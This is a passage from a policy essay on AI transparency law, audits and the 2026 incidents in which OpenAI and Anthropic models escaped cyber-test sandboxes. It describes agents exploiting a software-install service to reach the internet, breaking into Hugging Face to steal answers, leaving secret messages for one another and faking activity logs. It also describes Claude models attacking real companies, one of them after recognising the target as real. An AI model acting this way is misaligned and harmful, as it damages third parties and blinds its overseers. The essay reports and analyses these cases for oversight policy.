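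Even if OpenAI's reading is right, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model met the condition. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The company wrote the promise, interpreted it and ran the tests used to decide whether it applied.

The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December. The office pursues other AI cases. In January it ordered xAI to stop its chatbot from producing sexual images of people without their consent, and Attorney General Rob Bonta was building a unit to oversee AI, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The harm in such images is plain to anyone who sees them, but proving that a developer left out a safeguard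 requires access to the developer's records.

### A score for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a broader view of what AI developers publish. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each kind of information the company discloses, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how people use its main model.

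The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and the best-known developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies disclose enough to avoid embarrassment but see little benefit in doing better.

The fall is partly a result of changes to the index. The 2025 edition introduced new questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so its averages are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. It also came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has worked. The index measures openness rather than safety, because a developer gets the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for a reassuring one.

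### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for installing software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to move through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part.

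Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers on July 21. OpenAI had taken ten days to tell Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware. The company said it had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

OpenAI disclosed more on August 26 in a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack, and agents had gained administrator access to part of its own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

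OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

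In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of data, and it continued the attack after identifying the company as real. A second model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

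The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on July 24, notified the organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Meta also disclosed breakouts that summer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

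The disclosures led to some changes. OpenAI shut down the research model involved and tightened its network controls, accepting that this would slow its research. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside firms. These are sensible steps, but the public must rely on the companies' own accounts of how well they work.

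Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Attorneys general from 15 other states told OpenAI to keep its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. They argued that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama followed with a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General's office, 2026).

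In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It received the replies on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

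The companies may argue that the EU AI Act exempts research. But the Act also makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce the risks that arise during development, so the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to do that.

### Did the law produce the disclosures?

California's law probably did not make AI developers safer. At the August hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been injured or killed, so the only reportable category that might have applied was a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

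That category has an exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and KQED reads the exception as covering the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found this less clear, because OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. They had more doubt about whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law also requires, and about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all.

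In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The report makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but it came out after the state official had spoken.

Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that a developer must decide whether a model was deceptive, and how much more dangerous this makes the model, before knowing whether it has to report, when the purpose of reporting is to find out such things. Even when the law requires a report, the report must include little more than the date and a short summary.

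The disclosures seem instead to have come about because Hugging Face had good enough security to notice the attack and published first. OpenAI then had a strong reason to explain its part, since Hugging Face and others were already investigating. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's account, much as Tomar found that factory managers learned from competitors' emissions figures. This is the best evidence so far that disclosure can make AI developers safer, but these disclosures were voluntary.

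Voluntary disclosure is unreliable because a developer can usually stay silent if its victims notice nothing. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing intrusions that at least two of the victims had missed, but the German case stayed hidden for months. As KQED points out, other developers' silence doesn't mean their models have behaved any better.

OpenAI, which opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53. It suggests requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face. To inform the state, the law would also have to make developers report what they find.

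Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, though no one knows whether an auditor would have found the flaw in OpenAI's sandbox.

### What can outsiders measure?

Publication works best when firms' figures are comparable, when people can trace a harm to a particular firm, and when a figure improves only if the firm's conduct does. AI developers meet these conditions poorly.

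The number of incidents a developer finds depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic found six runs, about one in every 23,500 it reviewed. A developer that had reviewed nothing would have reported none and looked safer. Tracing an incident to its developer is also difficult. When Hugging Face first announced the attack, it described an autonomous agent but did not say who had built it.

Test scores are easier to compare, but they mean less as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a model's score as

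s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's real quality, ξ is a consistent bias, such as the benefit of having seen the questions in training, and ε is random error. B is the test's validity, meaning how well its questions separate the best current models. If B halves, the random part of the error doubles.

B falls because a question is most useful when the best models can only just answer it. Suppose two models both get the 90 easy questions right on a test of 100. The first model gets eight of the ten hard questions right, and the second gets five. Their scores, 98 and 95, look similar, but the second model fails more than twice as often. Once both models can answer every question, the test can't distinguish them.

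Writing hard new questions to test AI models requires scarce experts and costs more as the models improve. Whoever writes the questions captures only part of the benefit, so the market supplies too few. Coffee had made the same argument about research on companies. If the questions are published, developers can train their models on them, and the test can stop measuring what the models are able to do. Esposito and Zhang therefore want testers to keep the questions secret but publish their methods.

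Tests for dangerous behaviour can also mislead because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's incidents, the model that uploaded the malicious package behaved worse because it mistook the real internet for a simulation. It first reasoned that the upload would be wrong if the internet was real, but then convinced itself that it wasn't, partly because the date was 2026.

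Anthropic could reconstruct this mistake because the model had written out its reasoning, but developers may not always have such a record. Supporters of regulation warn that AI systems are doing more work on their own while revealing less about their internal reasoning, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser, who works for a research institute that wants mandatory audits, told the news agency that it was getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

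A developer could therefore report everything it knows and still leave out the main danger, because it hasn't discovered that danger. A chemical company can at least measure how much gas is in its tank. If an AI developer says its tests found no sign of deception, that may be true even if the model is deceptive.

### Who checks the developers?

Outside evaluators have revealed a lot, but within limits set by the developers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The evaluators agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious the security failures were, or how well the company had responded. Their report therefore contains much more about the agents than about the company's managers. Outside firms can also make mistakes. For months, neither Anthropic nor the outside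 firm Irregular noticed that the test machines were connected to the internet.

Mandatory audits could do more than voluntary ones, because a developer could not refuse them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would make the largest developers hire government-licensed auditors who report to federal officials. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most such plans the developers would choose and pay their auditors. An auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose that client to a more lenient competitor.

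Supporters reply that private auditors understand the technology better than an agency does and can update their methods faster, and that the government could take away a lenient auditor's licence. To do that, the agency would have to notice that the auditor is lenient, which is hard if accidents are rare.

A better solution is to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers working with the pollution regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more honest, and the factories polluted less. But AI audits are harder to recheck, because doing so may mean repeating weeks of work with access to a secret model, while rechecking a chimney only takes another sample.

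AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk could lose money if it judged wrongly. This should work fairly well for accidents like the one at Hugging Face. It would work less well for catastrophes, because a careless insurer could collect premiums for many years without a claim, and it can't lose more than it has.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about giving one private body too much power. Some lawmakers and developers want an AI version of FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. A body that could block a model's release would hold power over billions of dollars, and courts allow private bodies such power only under close government control. That control would make the body as slow as the agency it was meant to improve on.

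Cato proposes several specialised evaluators, each supervised by an agency that already works in the field, such as the federal cybersecurity agency for hacking. The evaluators could check one another's work, but only the government could punish a developer or block a model. However, a dangerous agent may not stay within one field. OpenAI's agents were hacking, but they had also escaped their developer's control, and each evaluator might leave that problem to another.

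Employees may see problems that no auditor would think to look for. Late changes to SB 53 narrowed its whistleblower protection to exclude most people who work for AI companies, according to San Francisco Public Press. The law protects staff whose job is to deal with the most serious risks, but may not protect a network engineer who notices AI agents leaving messages for one another.

Incident databases would let officials and researchers compare cases across companies. The OECD's incident database, for example, includes an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). AI wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that it does not represent its official views. Such a database helps people find cases that are already public, but it can't reveal one that a developer has kept secret.

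A government database could make AI developers safer if they had to report to it. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that developers be required to report only narrowly defined, severe events, with all other reporting left voluntary. They argue that vague or broad duties discourage honest reporting and give the agency too much poor data. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of more events, including near misses such as the theft of a model. To limit the burden, they would ask for a short notice first and details later.

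These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a duty can cover many events and still be precise. It is usually easier to determine whether a model entered an outside system without permission than whether it was deceptive. California could add unauthorised access to its list without making developers report every unusual thing a model does.

### Should Congress go beyond disclosure?

In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups asked for safety rules set by the government and mandatory, independent audits.

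By early December, Congress had three major proposals before it, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to arrange evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ in how much else they would control. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. It could also limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

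A licence needed only for release would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the research model that mainly drove it was never meant for release. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have seen the warning signs in May or June. Liability would have given OpenAI a reason to spend more on its sandbox, though only up to the damage it expected to pay for.

There is a reasonable case for requiring only disclosure for now. Officials don't yet know which safety rules work, and a rule written for today's models may be useless in a year. Large developers may welcome licences that keep out smaller competitors. A national law would do little about models that people can already download, many of them built abroad. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

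Gailmard and colleagues add that government agencies often already have the powers they need and mainly lack information. The state attorneys general used ordinary consumer and privacy laws to act on OpenAI's disclosure, without waiting for Congress.

The case for stopping at disclosure relies on laws that mostly work after someone has been harmed, which is acceptable for a stolen database but not for a catastrophe. It also assumes that the disclosure law collects the important facts, but SB 53 missed the most important incidents of its first year. Even people who hold this view should therefore want a better disclosure law.

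Democrats will control Congress from January and may find some Republican support for regulating AI, according to the Associated Press. But President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and prefers to let companies regulate themselves.
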